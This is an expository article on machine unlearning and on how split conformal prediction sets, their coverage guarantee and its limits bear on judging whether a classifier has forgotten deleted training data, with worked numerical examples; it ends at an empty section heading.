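# Conformal prediction sets and their use in judging whether a model has forgotten data

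## What machine unlearning is and how forgetting is usually measured

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training data no longer influence it, or so that it loses a particular piece of knowledge or ability. Privacy law motivated most of the early work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, but a model trained on those data may have memorised parts of them, so deleting the original files may leave some of the data in the model. Anyone who proposes an unlearning method also has to show that it works, but nobody can look inside a neural network to check whether it still holds a particular photograph. Researchers judge from the model's outputs instead. Since 2025, some of them have used conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's output into a set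 of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability.

Much of this research uses image classifiers. A classifier takes an input and returns one probability for each possible label, and the probabilities add up to 1. For a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, a model might return 0.90 for "cat", 0.07 for "dog", and a total of 0.03 for the other eight labels. The model's prediction is the label with the highest probability.

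A confidence of 0.90 means a 90% chance of being right only if about nine in ten of the images that receive 0.90 belong to the predicted class, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Training pushes the probability of the correct label towards 1 on the training images, and in a large network this can continue after the network has stopped improving on images it has never seen. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed on several vision and language tasks that the networks' confidences "do not represent true probabilities". According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), older image models are overconfident, especially on images unlike their training data, while current ones tend to be underconfident on familiar images. A raw 0.90 therefore means different things in different models, and possibly in the same model before and after someone alters its weights.

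### The retrained model as the reference

The forget set is the training data to be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Discarding the model and training a new one from scratch on only the retain set is certain to work, because the forget set cannot influence a model that was never trained on it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) bases its definition of unlearning on this kind of retraining. Under that definition, training on an example and then unlearning it must produce the same distribution of models as never training on it.

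The definition speaks of a distribution because training is random. The order of the images varies from run to run, as do the starting weights, and two runs on identical data end in different places. A weaker definition, borrowed from a branch of privacy research called differential privacy, asks only that the two distributions be close. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ,

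and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical, and larger values tolerate a larger difference.

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, relay two objections from earlier work to using retraining as the test of forgetting. First, training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce nearly the same weights, so reaching weights that a retrained model might have had does not prove that anything was forgotten. Second, changing the training settings shifts the whole distribution of retrained models, so a method may have succeeded in forgetting even if its result does not match one particular retrained model. Most experiments still use the retrained model as their reference.

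But retraining takes too much computation to be the everyday solution. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, needed about 42 minutes to retrain ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, against a little over 2 minutes for a simple approximate method. Spending 42 minutes on every deletion request would be hard to sustain, and for a large language model even one retraining is often impractical. Nor can an engineer simply subtract the unwanted example, since each update to the weights depends on all the updates before it, so the example affects every later update. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions by vote, so that a deletion requires retraining only one model. This made unlearning 4.63 times faster on a simple dataset of purchases but only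 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a much harder image collection, and it has to be set up before training.

### Methods that avoid retraining

Most research is on approximate methods, which modify the trained model. Seven of them recur in the experiments with conformal prediction.

Finetuning trains the model for a few more rounds on the retain set alone, in the hope that it will lose what it learned from the forget set. Random labelling, the method of *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020), trains the model on the forget set with randomly chosen wrong labels. Gradient ascent, for which researchers usually cite *Unrolling SGD* (2021), changes the weights to increase the loss on the forget set, where the loss is the measure of error that training normally reduces. This often damages the rest of the model, and NegGrad+ counters the damage by mixing in ordinary training on the retain set. SCRUB uses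 the original model as a teacher and trains a copy to match its outputs on the retain set while moving away from them on the forget set. Kurmanji and colleagues introduced both NegGrad+ and SCRUB.

The last two methods change only selected weights. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) proposes selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which involves no further training. SSD estimates how important each weight is to the forget set and to the training data as a whole, then shrinks the weights that are disproportionately important to the forget set. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes Salun, which applies random labelling but updates only the weights to which the loss on the forget set is most sensitive, by default half of them.

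### Two aims under one name

Deleting a customer's photographs from a face recogniser and removing knowledge of bomb-making from a chatbot are both called unlearning. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that these are different problems. The first, which they call "untraining", removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set, and its reference is a model retrained without them. They keep the word "unlearning" for the second, which removes an unwanted concept or behaviour that the forget set only samples. Its reference is a model trained without any examples of that concept or behaviour, including those outside the forget set.

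The two aims can call for opposite actions. Suppose someone deletes a hundred ordinary cat pictures from CIFAR-10. A model retrained without them learns cats from the thousands that remain and still recognises most of the deleted hundred. If the original model had not memorised the deleted pictures, removing their influence means leaving the model almost unchanged, whereas removing its ability to recognise cats would take a drastic change. The deleted pictures that a retrained model gets wrong are mostly odd ones, such as a cat labelled "truck", where the original model could only have produced the assigned label by having seen that example.

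Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, make a similar distinction but apply the term to the other side of it. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They object that papers on large language models also use it for making certain outputs less likely, scrambling the model's internal representations, overwriting facts, training the model to refuse, and adding filters that leave the weights untouched. These methods need not remove the influence of any data. Their best example is a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to mathematical problems. If it later refuses to answer those problems, a test that measures only failed answers counts them as forgotten. The model may still be better at mathematics in general because of the stolen solutions,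 a gain that a retrained model would lack. Yoon and colleagues also cite experiments in which rephrasing a question, training the model a little further, or storing the weights at lower precision brought back supposedly forgotten content.

Yoon and colleagues address three reasonable objections to their definition, which depends on retraining. They agree that preventing users from extracting the information is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs. If retraining a large model is too expensive, they say researchers should name a substitute, such as a version of the model saved before the disputed data was added, and state what it fails to capture. They also accept that a retrained model may still give the "forgotten" answer because the same fact appears elsewhere in its training data. This last concession matters most for measurement, because it means that a correct answer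 is not in itself a sign that unlearning has failed under their definition.

The meaning of "machine unlearning" is not yet settled. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (September 2026) applies the term to removing a language model's knowledge of deprecated programming interfaces, which is the second aim.

### Accuracy and membership

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, removed 5,000 images, a random tenth of their CIFAR-10 training set, and retrained ResNet-18 on the rest. Results from the retrained model show what the usual measurements look like when the removed images have certainly been forgotten.

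| Measurement | What it records | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning accuracy | Share of the forget set that the model misclassifies | 8.62% |
| Retain accuracy | Share of the retain set that it classifies correctly | 99.69% |
| Test accuracy | Share of unseen test images that it classifies correctly | 91.83% |

Unlearning accuracy is a confusing name, because it measures the error rate on the forget set. Here the retrained model misclassifies 431 of the 5,000 forget-set images, or 8.62%, and classifies the other 4,569 correctly without having trained on them. Its test accuracy of 91.83% means that it gets 8.17% of the test images wrong. The two error rates should be close because the retrained model has not seen either set of images before. When Shi and colleagues removed half of the training data, both rates rose, to 10.98% on the forget set and 10.84% on the test set. In the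 experiments of Jia and colleagues, whose retrained model was more accurate, the rates were 5.41% and 5.58%, respectively.

When the deleted images are a random selection, the right unlearning accuracy is the model's ordinary error rate, which is far below 100%. Jia and colleagues warn that a higher value "is not necessarily better". Too high a value can do harm because, as Kurmanji and colleagues explain, conspicuously bad performance on an example can reveal that somebody asked for its deletion, which that person wanted to keep private. Judged against the ordinary error rate in the tests of Shi and colleagues, finetuning's score of 3.8% meant the model had forgotten too little, and NegGrad+'s 8.7% was almost exactly right.

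The target accuracy on the forget set depends on what was deleted and why. If the forget set is an entire class, a retrained model has no examples from which to learn that label, and the retrained models of Jia and colleagues got 100% of the forget set wrong. Kurmanji and colleagues also want the highest possible error when the aim is to remove a bias, because the labels in the forget set are then ones that the model should never give.

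Accuracy uses only the model's top label. A membership inference attack uses more of the output to guess whether an example was in the training data, because models usually do better on examples they trained on. Shi and colleagues used a simple version, training a small classifier to separate retain-set images (members) from test images (non-members) by the model's confidence, and then running it on the forget set. For the retrained model, the classifier labelled 86.9% of the forget set as members, although that model had not trained on any of those images.

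The likely reason is that the retrained model is also highly confident about most unseen images, so confidence alone barely separates the two groups. The target is again the retrained model's own figure, 86.9%, not zero. Jia and colleagues instead report the share of the forget set judged to be non-members, which was 13.1% for their retrained model. The two results agree almost perfectly when both are expressed as the share judged to be members.

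Kurmanji and colleagues use a version whose score is easier to interpret. Their attacker learns to tell forget-set images from test images by the model's loss, and the ideal accuracy is 50%, which is chance. When the forget set was a whole class, the attacker was right 71% of the time against the original ResNet and 49% against the retrained one. But simple attacks are fragile. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) found that adding or removing a few samples from the attack's training data could send its score to 0 or 1. More careful attacks, calibrated for each example, need many extra models. No attack on the forget set alone can test the second aim of unlearning, because a model may show no trace of those images and still retain everything it learned about their class.

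Unlearning accuracy counts all 431 mistakes equally as forgetting, however close the model came to the right label. For example, the model could label two deleted pictures of cats "dog", giving the first a probability of 0.49 for "dog" and 0.48 for "cat", and the second 0.98 for "dog" and almost nothing for "cat". *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu et al., 2025) raises a related concern about language models, where a fact that seems to be gone can persist through other facts connected with it, and finds that current evaluations tend to overestimate forgetting. With a classifier, one can at least look at the remaining probabilities, or check whether the true label still belongs in a set of plausible ones. One can then ask whether the right label comes any closer than it would in a model that had never seen the image.

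## How split conformal prediction builds a set of labels, and why its coverage holds

In split conformal prediction, the user chooses alpha, the highest rate at which the set of labels may leave out the true one. With an alpha of 0.1, the coverage, which is how often the set contains the true label, is at least 90%, averaged over new inputs and over the random choice of the examples used to tune the method. The number of labels varies by input, so a clear photograph of a cat may get the set {cat} and a blurred one {cat, dog, deer}.

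### The procedure

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual version of conformal prediction, which takes only a few lines of code.

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way, but keep n labelled examples out of the training. These form the calibration set.
2. Compute a nonconformity score for the true label of each calibration example. The score is a number that is high when the label fits the input badly according to the model. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the label.
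3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This score is the threshold, q.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label, and admit each label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If s(x, y) is the score of label y for input x, the prediction set is

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

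Building the set requires the true labels of the calibration examples but not the true label of the new input, because step 4 tries every possible label.

Split conformal prediction uses only the model's output probabilities, so a person can build the sets without access to the model's weights, architecture or training method. The probabilities don't have to be accurate. If a network is overconfident, it will give some calibration examples, which it has not seen before, a very low probability for their true label. Those examples get high scores, which raise the threshold and let more labels into the sets.

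*Conformal Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay, 2025), which uses the same procedure to study unlearning, points out that the guarantee holds for any model parameters because it comes from the calibration. The procedure therefore gives valid sets for a model before and after unlearning, and for a model retrained from scratch, provided each has its own threshold. A probability of 0.2 may be enough to put the true label in one model's set but not in another's, so whether a label is in the set depends on the model's outputs for the calibration examples as well as for the photograph in question.

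### A worked example

Suppose the calibration set has 19 photographs, and that one minus the probability of the true label comes to the following values, in order:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.41, 0.52, 0.64, 0.78, 0.93.

With alpha at 0.1, k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. The threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.78, so the set includes every label whose probability under the model is at least 0.22.

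A confident prediction might assign a probability of 0.90 to "cat", 0.07 to "dog" and a total of 0.03 to the other eight labels. "Cat" then has a score of 0.10, which is below the threshold. "Dog" scores 0.93 and every other label scores at least 0.97, all above the threshold, so the set is {cat}.

The model was less sure about the deleted picture of a cat for which it returned 0.49 for "dog" and 0.48 for "cat". The scores are 0.51 and 0.52, so the set is {dog, cat}. It contains the true label even though the model's best answer is wrong. For the other deleted cat, which received 0.98 for "dog", the set is just {dog}. Unlearning accuracy counts both pictures as forgotten, but their prediction sets differ.

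Lowering alpha to 0.05 makes k = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19. The threshold becomes the largest score, 0.93, so a label now needs a probability of only 0.07 to enter the set. "Dog" joins "cat" in the set for the confident prediction, although the model and the photograph are the same.

With 19 calibration examples, 0.05 is the lowest alpha that doesn't make the sets useless. With 18 examples, k = ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈18.05⌉ = 19, and there is no 19th score. Angelopoulos and Bates set the threshold to infinity in this case, so every set contains all the labels. These sets meet the guarantee but carry no information, and the true label of a deleted photograph would be in them whatever the unlearning had done. In general, n must be at least 1/α − 1, which means 9 examples for an alpha of 0.1, 19 for 0.05 and 99 for 0.01. Calibration sets are usually much bigger than this minimum, and Angelopoulos and Bates give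 500 as an example of a moderate size.

### The proof

The proof rests on one assumption about the data, called exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define it as follows: random examples Z₁, …, Zₘ are exchangeable if, for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to m,

(Z₁, …, Zₘ) has the same joint distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(m)).

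The proof assumes, loosely, that the examples are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition. Draws without replacement from a fixed pool also meet it, even though they are dependent, since removing one photograph changes what is left. It is therefore enough to shuffle a pool of photographs that the model never trained on and split it into a calibration part and a test part. The proof no longer applies if the new inputs come from a different source.

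Suppose first that no two scores are equal. Once the model is trained, the same fixed function scores every example, so if the examples are exchangeable, their scores are too. Let S be the score of the new example's true label. All orders of S and the n calibration scores are equally likely, so S has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of taking each rank, from lowest to highest.

The true label is in the set when S ≤ q, and q is the kth smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when at most k − 1 of the calibration scores lie below S, which is the same as S having rank k or lower among all n + 1. There are k such ranks, so

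P(true label in the set) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1).

Rounding up never makes the numerator smaller, and it adds less than 1. Therefore

1 − α ≤ P(true label in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

In the example above, the 19 calibration scores divide the number line into 20 gaps. The new score is equally likely to fall into any of them, and 18 of them lie below the threshold, so the coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%. With 500 calibration examples and an alpha of 0.05, the coverage is 476/501, or about 95.01%. The proof doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation, so it holds for small calibration sets as well as large ones.

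It also explains the n + 1 in the formula for k. Suppose there are 10 calibration examples and alpha is 0.1. The formula gives k = ⌈9.9⌉ = 10, so the threshold is the 10th smallest score. A new score has 11 possible ranks, and 10 of them are low enough, so the coverage is 10/11, or 91%. The 9th smallest score would cover nine of the ten calibration examples, but its coverage for a new example would be 9/11, or 82%, which is short of the 90% target.

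If scores can tie, the lower bound on coverage still holds, but the upper bound is looser. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in the textbook that the upper bound increases by the probability that the new score ties with at least one calibration score. In the extreme case, a model gives each of ten labels a probability of 0.1 whatever the photograph shows. All the scores are then 0.9, the threshold is 0.9, and every set contains all ten labels, so the coverage is 100% even though the user asked for 90%. Adding a little random noise to the scores breaks the ties and restores the original upper bound.

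### Why the calibration examples stay out of training

Calibration needs examples that the model was not trained on, even though the training data are already labelled and plentiful. A model usually does better on examples it has trained on, so scores from its training images would tend to be too low, and a new image's score would no longer be equally likely to take any rank among them. The threshold would then also tend to be too low, and the sets for new images would miss the true label more often than the user had allowed.

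Split conformal prediction avoids this problem by setting some examples aside. Full conformal prediction, which is older, instead adds the new example to the training data, so that it is treated exactly like the others. Since the new example's label is unknown, the method tries each possible label in turn. It adds the new input with that label, trains the model on everything, and checks whether the added example's score is unusually high compared with the others. If not, the label goes into the set. When the method tries the true label, all the examples have played the same part in training, so their scores are exchangeable, provided the training algorithm does not depend on the order of the data.

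Full conformal prediction uses all the data for training, but it requires too much computation to be practical for a neural network. With ten labels, every new photograph requires ten trainings. Jia and colleagues needed 42 minutes to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so at that speed the set for one photograph would take seven hours. The split version trains a single model, but on fewer examples, which can make the sets somewhat larger. Studies of large networks generally use the split version.

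The idea of trying every label goes back to Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik's *Learning by Transduction* (2013), a 1998 paper that went online later. They used support vector machines, which draw a boundary between two classes. The support vectors are the examples on the edge of the margin around this boundary or inside the margin, and there are usually few of them. They gave a new example each label in turn and fitted the machine each time. Suppose that under one label only 5% of the examples are support vectors, and the new example is one of them. If that label were correct, the new example would be no more likely than any other to be among the 5%. The method therefore predicts the other label with 95% confidence.

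In a small experiment, they trained on 800 handwritten digits and tested on 100, all of them twos or sevens. The new method made five mistakes and left one digit undecided, while an ordinary support vector machine made one mistake. They concluded that the best confidence and the best accuracy are partly different goals, and proposed attaching their measure of confidence to the ordinary machine's predictions.

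Vovk studied under the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, and Angelopoulos and Bates trace the nonconformity score back to Kolmogorov's work on what makes one element of a sequence atypical of the rest. In 1999 Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders recast the method in terms of p-values, which are the ranks in the proof above expressed as numbers between 0 and 1. Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version in 2002, for predicting numbers rather than labels. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003 while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, published in 2005, with Vovk and Gammerman.

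### A worse model has the same coverage and larger sets

The proof does not require the model to be accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates consider scores that are random noise. When alpha is 0.1, each label then has about a 90% chance of entering the set, so in a ten-label problem the sets contain nine random labels on average. These sets are useless, even though they contain the true label 90% of the time.

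Real models show the same pattern more mildly. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) built sets for nine networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, with a target of 90% coverage. Using one minus a label's probability as its score, all nine reached the target almost exactly. Sets from ResNeXt-101, which classified 79.3% of the images correctly, averaged 1.65 labels, while sets from ShuffleNet, which classified 69.4% correctly, averaged 4.14.

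They also applied networks that others had trained on ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of images on which the networks make more mistakes. The accuracy of ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. After calibration on images from the new collection, coverage was again 90.0%, but the average set (built with a different score) grew from 2.11 labels to 5.69.

Coverage on new images therefore cannot show whether an unlearning method has damaged the model. Recalibrating after unlearning, as the procedure requires, keeps that coverage close to 1 − α even if the model is nearly ruined. Damage would appear in the size of the sets, because a badly damaged model needs large sets to keep the same coverage. This makes large sets ambiguous for the forget set, since a large set is more likely to contain the true label of a deleted photograph even if the model has lost everything it knew about that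 photograph.

### Three scores for the same probabilities

Coverage holds for any score that is a function of the input and the label, but the choice of score determines which labels are included in the set. For example, a model might give a photograph a probability of 0.45 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog", 0.12 for "deer", 0.06 for "frog", 0.04 for "horse" and 0.03 for the other five labels combined.

| Label | Probability | One minus probability | Adaptive | Regularised adaptive |
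|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| deer | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| frog | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| horse | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.27 |

The scores lie on different scales, so each needs its own calibration. Suppose the threshold is 0.78 for one minus the probability, which gives the set {cat, dog}; 0.95 for the adaptive score, which gives {cat, dog, deer, frog}; and 1.00 for the regularised score, which gives {cat, dog, deer}. If the photograph shows a deer, the first set misses the true label and the other two contain it, even though all three use the same model, photograph and alpha.

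**One minus the probability**, used as the score, gives the smallest sets on average, provided the model's probabilities are correct. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) prove this in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*. Adding a label to a photograph's set always increases its size by one, and raises the chance that the set contains the true label by that label's probability. The smallest sets with 90% coverage therefore come from adding the most probable pairs of photograph and label first and stopping when coverage reaches 90%. This amounts to using one minimum probability for all photographs.

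When a photograph is easy, one label has a probability near 1 and clears the single minimum. When it is hard, the probability is spread over many labels, and few or none reach the minimum. Hard photographs therefore get sets that are too small, even if the probabilities are perfectly correct, while easy ones keep the average coverage at its target. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) set out to fix this problem in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*.

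**The adaptive score** of a label is its own probability plus the probabilities of all the more probable labels, so "deer" scores 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.87. If the model's probabilities were correct, adding labels from the most probable downwards until their probabilities summed to 90% would give a set with a 90% chance of containing the true label. Since real probabilities are not correct, the threshold comes from the calibration set. If the sets have to add up to 93% of the model's probability before they cover 90% of the calibration examples, the threshold is 93%. With this score, a hard photograph gets a large set because it takes many small probabilities to reach the threshold.

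Romano and colleagues also multiply the label's own probability by a random number u between 0 and 1 before adding it to the sum. This makes ties practically impossible and brings the coverage down to almost exactly 1 − α. It changes any one set by at most one label, but a label near the cutoff can be in the set on one run and out of it on the next, even if the model hasn't changed.

**The regularised score** deals with a problem that appears when there are many labels. ImageNet has hundreds of labels that are almost impossible for any given photograph, and their order is close to random. For some calibration images the true label sits deep in this tail. The adaptive threshold has to rise far enough to cover a share of them, and it then admits long tails of irrelevant labels everywhere else. Angelopoulos and colleagues, in the ImageNet study, add a penalty for each step down the ranking:

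s(x, y) = (probability of all labels above y) + u × (probability of y) + λ × max(0, rank of y − k_reg).

Labels up to rank k_reg have no penalty, and the penalty then grows by λ with each further rank. The table above uses k_reg = 2, λ = 0.1 and, for simplicity, u = 1. With ResNet-152 and a coverage target of 90%, the average set had 10.4 labels under the adaptive score, 2.09 under the regularised score and 1.76 under one minus the probability. All three scores reached the target.

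The same study groups 20,000 images by the rank the model gave the true label and reports the coverage for each group. The regularised column uses λ = 0.01 and k_reg = 5.

| Rank of the true label | Images | One minus probability | Adaptive | Regularised adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,668 | 100% | 95% | 96% |
| 2–3 | 2,578 | 81% | 78% | 80% |
| 4–6 | 717 | 23% | 68% | 70% |
| 7–10 | 334 | 0% | 63% | 60% |
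| 11–100 | 622 | 0% | 55% | 26% |
| 101–1,000 | 81 | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The zeros under one minus the probability occur because that score excludes any label below a minimum probability. A label in seventh place cannot have a probability above 1/7, because six other labels have at least as much, and 1/7 was evidently below the minimum. The adaptive score has no such minimum, and its sets for the hardest images averaged almost 100 labels.

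ResNet-152 misclassified the 4,332 images in this table whose true label is not in first place. The prediction set still contained the true label for about 52% of them when the score was one minus the probability, and for about 71% with the adaptive score. The network had not trained on any of these images. So when a model misclassifies an image it has never seen, the set often still contains the true label, and how often depends heavily on the score. To judge forgetting by counting such cases in a forget set, one therefore needs to compare the count with that of a retrained model, using the same score and the same alpha.

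### How a set can be empty

The rule in step 4 can produce an empty set. When the score is one minus the probability, this happens if even the most probable label falls below the minimum probability. Suppose a more accurate model has a calibration threshold of 0.30, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.70. The photograph with 0.49 for "dog" and 0.48 for "cat" then gets an empty set.

Empty sets can result from asking for less coverage than the model can easily provide. The retrained model of Shi and colleagues classified 91.83% of the test images correctly. Labels enter a set in order of probability, so every non-empty set contains the top label. If no set were empty, coverage would be at least 91.83%. With an alpha of 0.1, a large calibration set and no ties, coverage must be about 90%, so some sets must be empty. With an alpha of 0.05, coverage must exceed the model's accuracy,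 so some sets need a second label. Sadinle and colleagues find the same pattern in an artificial problem with three overlapping classes. Some inputs have empty sets when the allowed error is 20%, fewer do at 10%, and none do at 5%, where many more inputs have two or three labels. Inputs that resemble none of the classes can also have empty sets.

The random element in the adaptive score can also produce empty sets. In an example from Romano and colleagues, three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the user wants only 50% coverage. Always returning the top label would give 60%, so the method returns it five times out of six and an empty set otherwise, which gives 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5. On ImageNet, the adaptive sets in the table above covered only 95% of the images whose true label was ranked first. A set that leaves out the top label leaves out every other label too, so about 5%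 of the images that the network classified correctly had an empty set. Angelopoulos and colleagues note in the same study that even with a perfect classifier, the ideal version of the adaptive method would return the correct label with probability 1 − α and an empty set with probability α.

An empty set is easy to misread as a sign of forgetting. A measure that checks only whether the set contains the true label will record the example as forgotten, even though the set leaves out every other label too and the model may have classified the example correctly. Anyone who counts missing true labels should at least report how many of the sets were empty.

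Angelopoulos and Bates avoid empty sets by changing the adaptive rule so that it always includes the label that brings the running total to or past the threshold. This guarantees at least one label and makes the coverage slightly higher than necessary. For sets built with a minimum probability, Sadinle and colleagues suggest either adding the model's top label to every empty set or lowering the classes' minimum probabilities step by step, adding as few labels as possible, until no input has an empty set. The first method is quick and cannot reduce the coverage, but it hides uncertainty. For example, the photograph with 0.49 for "dog" and 0.48 for "cat" gets the set {dog}, which doesn't show that "cat" was almost as probable. Sadinle and colleagues recommend the second method for finding ambiguous inputs, since it can include both labels when two are nearly tied.

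## What the coverage guarantee does not promise

Coverage of 95% is an average over many photographs and many possible calibration sets. Someone judging unlearning usually has a single calibration set and cares about one group of photographs, the forget set, which the original model saw in training. Coverage for that group can be well above or below 95% without contradicting the proof.

### Coverage is an average over inputs

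Suppose 200 of 10,000 test photographs show a rare class. If the prediction sets omit the true label for 60 of these and for 440 of the others, coverage is 95% overall, but 70% for the rare class and 95.5% for everything else. Statisticians call the overall figure marginal coverage, and they call the figure for a particular class, group or input conditional coverage.

Coverage can vary widely between classes even when overall coverage is close to its target. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, built sets for ImageNet with a target of 90% and got 89.8% overall. The sets contained the true label for 99.2% of the flamingos but only 50.8% of the water jugs. If an engineer applied an unlearning method to water jugs and then found that the sets missed half of new water jugs, the method might have had no effect.

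Ideally, coverage would be 95% at every input. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If inputs are so varied that the same one is very unlikely to appear twice, a method with this guarantee must include each label, right or wrong, with a probability of at least 95% at almost every input. With ten labels, the sets would then contain at least 9.5 labels on average. This is because the calibration set almost certainly has no copy of the new photograph, and without assumptions, the labels of similar photographs give no information about its label.

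In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) considered a weaker guarantee: 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however the group is defined. A crude way to get this is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in a single group of 10%, the miss rate in that group is then at most 0.5/10, or 5%. But the higher overall coverage makes the sets much larger. For predictions of numbers, they proved that no method can do substantially better than this kind of crude solution.

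Coverage can still be guaranteed for groups that the user names in advance. To get the right coverage for each class, Vovk computes a separate threshold from that class's calibration examples and compares each label's score with the threshold for that label. The ranking argument then applies within every class. The same method works for other fixed groups, such as patients in different age bands.

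Calibrating each class separately takes a lot of data, because each class needs at least 19 calibration examples for an alpha of 0.05. Shi and colleagues calibrated on 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, or about 200 per class. Spread evenly over 100 classes, 2,000 images would give 20 per class, which is barely enough. Over 200 classes they would give 10, which is too few, so every set would contain all 200 labels.

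Even a class that meets the minimum can have poor coverage. With 10 calibration examples and an alpha of 0.1, a class's threshold is the highest of its ten scores. If all ten come from the 80% of the class with the lowest scores, coverage for the class will be below 80%. The probability of this is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, so we would expect it to happen in about 107 of 1,000 such classes. Ding and colleagues therefore pool classes with similar score distributions and compute one threshold per cluster. This guarantees coverage for each cluster, but for a single class only to the extent that its scores resemble those of the rest of its cluster.

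More recent work proposes other compromises. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) set each class's threshold between a class-specific threshold and the one shared by all classes, and test this on species photo datasets with up to 8,142 classes. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) also lists the option of weighting the inputs by a chosen function and requiring the right coverage on the weighted average.

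Separate thresholds don't help with the photographs that a model misclassifies, because nobody can identify them without knowing the true labels. Coverage on those photographs can be far from the overall coverage, as it was for ResNet-152 on ImageNet.

### Coverage also depends on the calibration set

In the worked example, 19 calibration photographs gave a threshold of 0.78. Another 19 would have given a different threshold, and coverage on all later photographs would have been somewhat higher or lower. The promised 90% is the average over such draws of calibration photographs, but a user who calibrates once gets the coverage that results from a single draw.

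How much this coverage varies is known exactly, provided the examples are independent draws from one source and no scores tie. Replace each score by the share of all new examples that would score no higher. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model. A threshold's coverage is simply its own share, so it behaves like the kth smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. Such a number follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on that interval:

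coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

Its mean is k/(n + 1), the same coverage as in the proof. Its variance is

k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)), or roughly α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

With 2,000 calibration examples and an alpha of 0.05, k is 1,901 and coverage follows a Beta(1901, 100) distribution. Its mean is 95.0% and its standard deviation is 0.49 percentage points, so about 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 94.0% and 95.9%. Coverage varies much more with smaller calibration sets, as these figures for an alpha of 0.05 show.

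| Calibration examples | Distribution of coverage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(19, 1) | 4.8 points |
| 100 | Beta(96, 5) | 2.1 points |
| 500 | Beta(476, 25) | 1.0 point |
| 2,000 | Beta(1901, 100) | 0.5 points |
| 10,000 | Beta(9501, 500) | 0.2 points |

A user who wants more than correct average coverage can choose a stricter threshold. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the Beta distribution to find the least strict threshold that reaches the target coverage with a chosen probability. For a 90% chance of at least 95% coverage with 2,000 calibration examples, the user takes the 1,913th smallest score instead of the 1,901st, which is like lowering alpha from 5% to 4.4%. An older, simpler formula from Vovk would lower alpha to 2.6%, making the prediction sets larger than necessary.

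If two unlearned models cover 94.6% and 95.2% of the same images, one calibration set is not enough to rank them. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest splitting the held-out data at random into calibration and test parts at least 100 times and looking at the whole range of results. This takes little compute, because the model has to score each example only once.

### When new inputs differ from the calibration inputs

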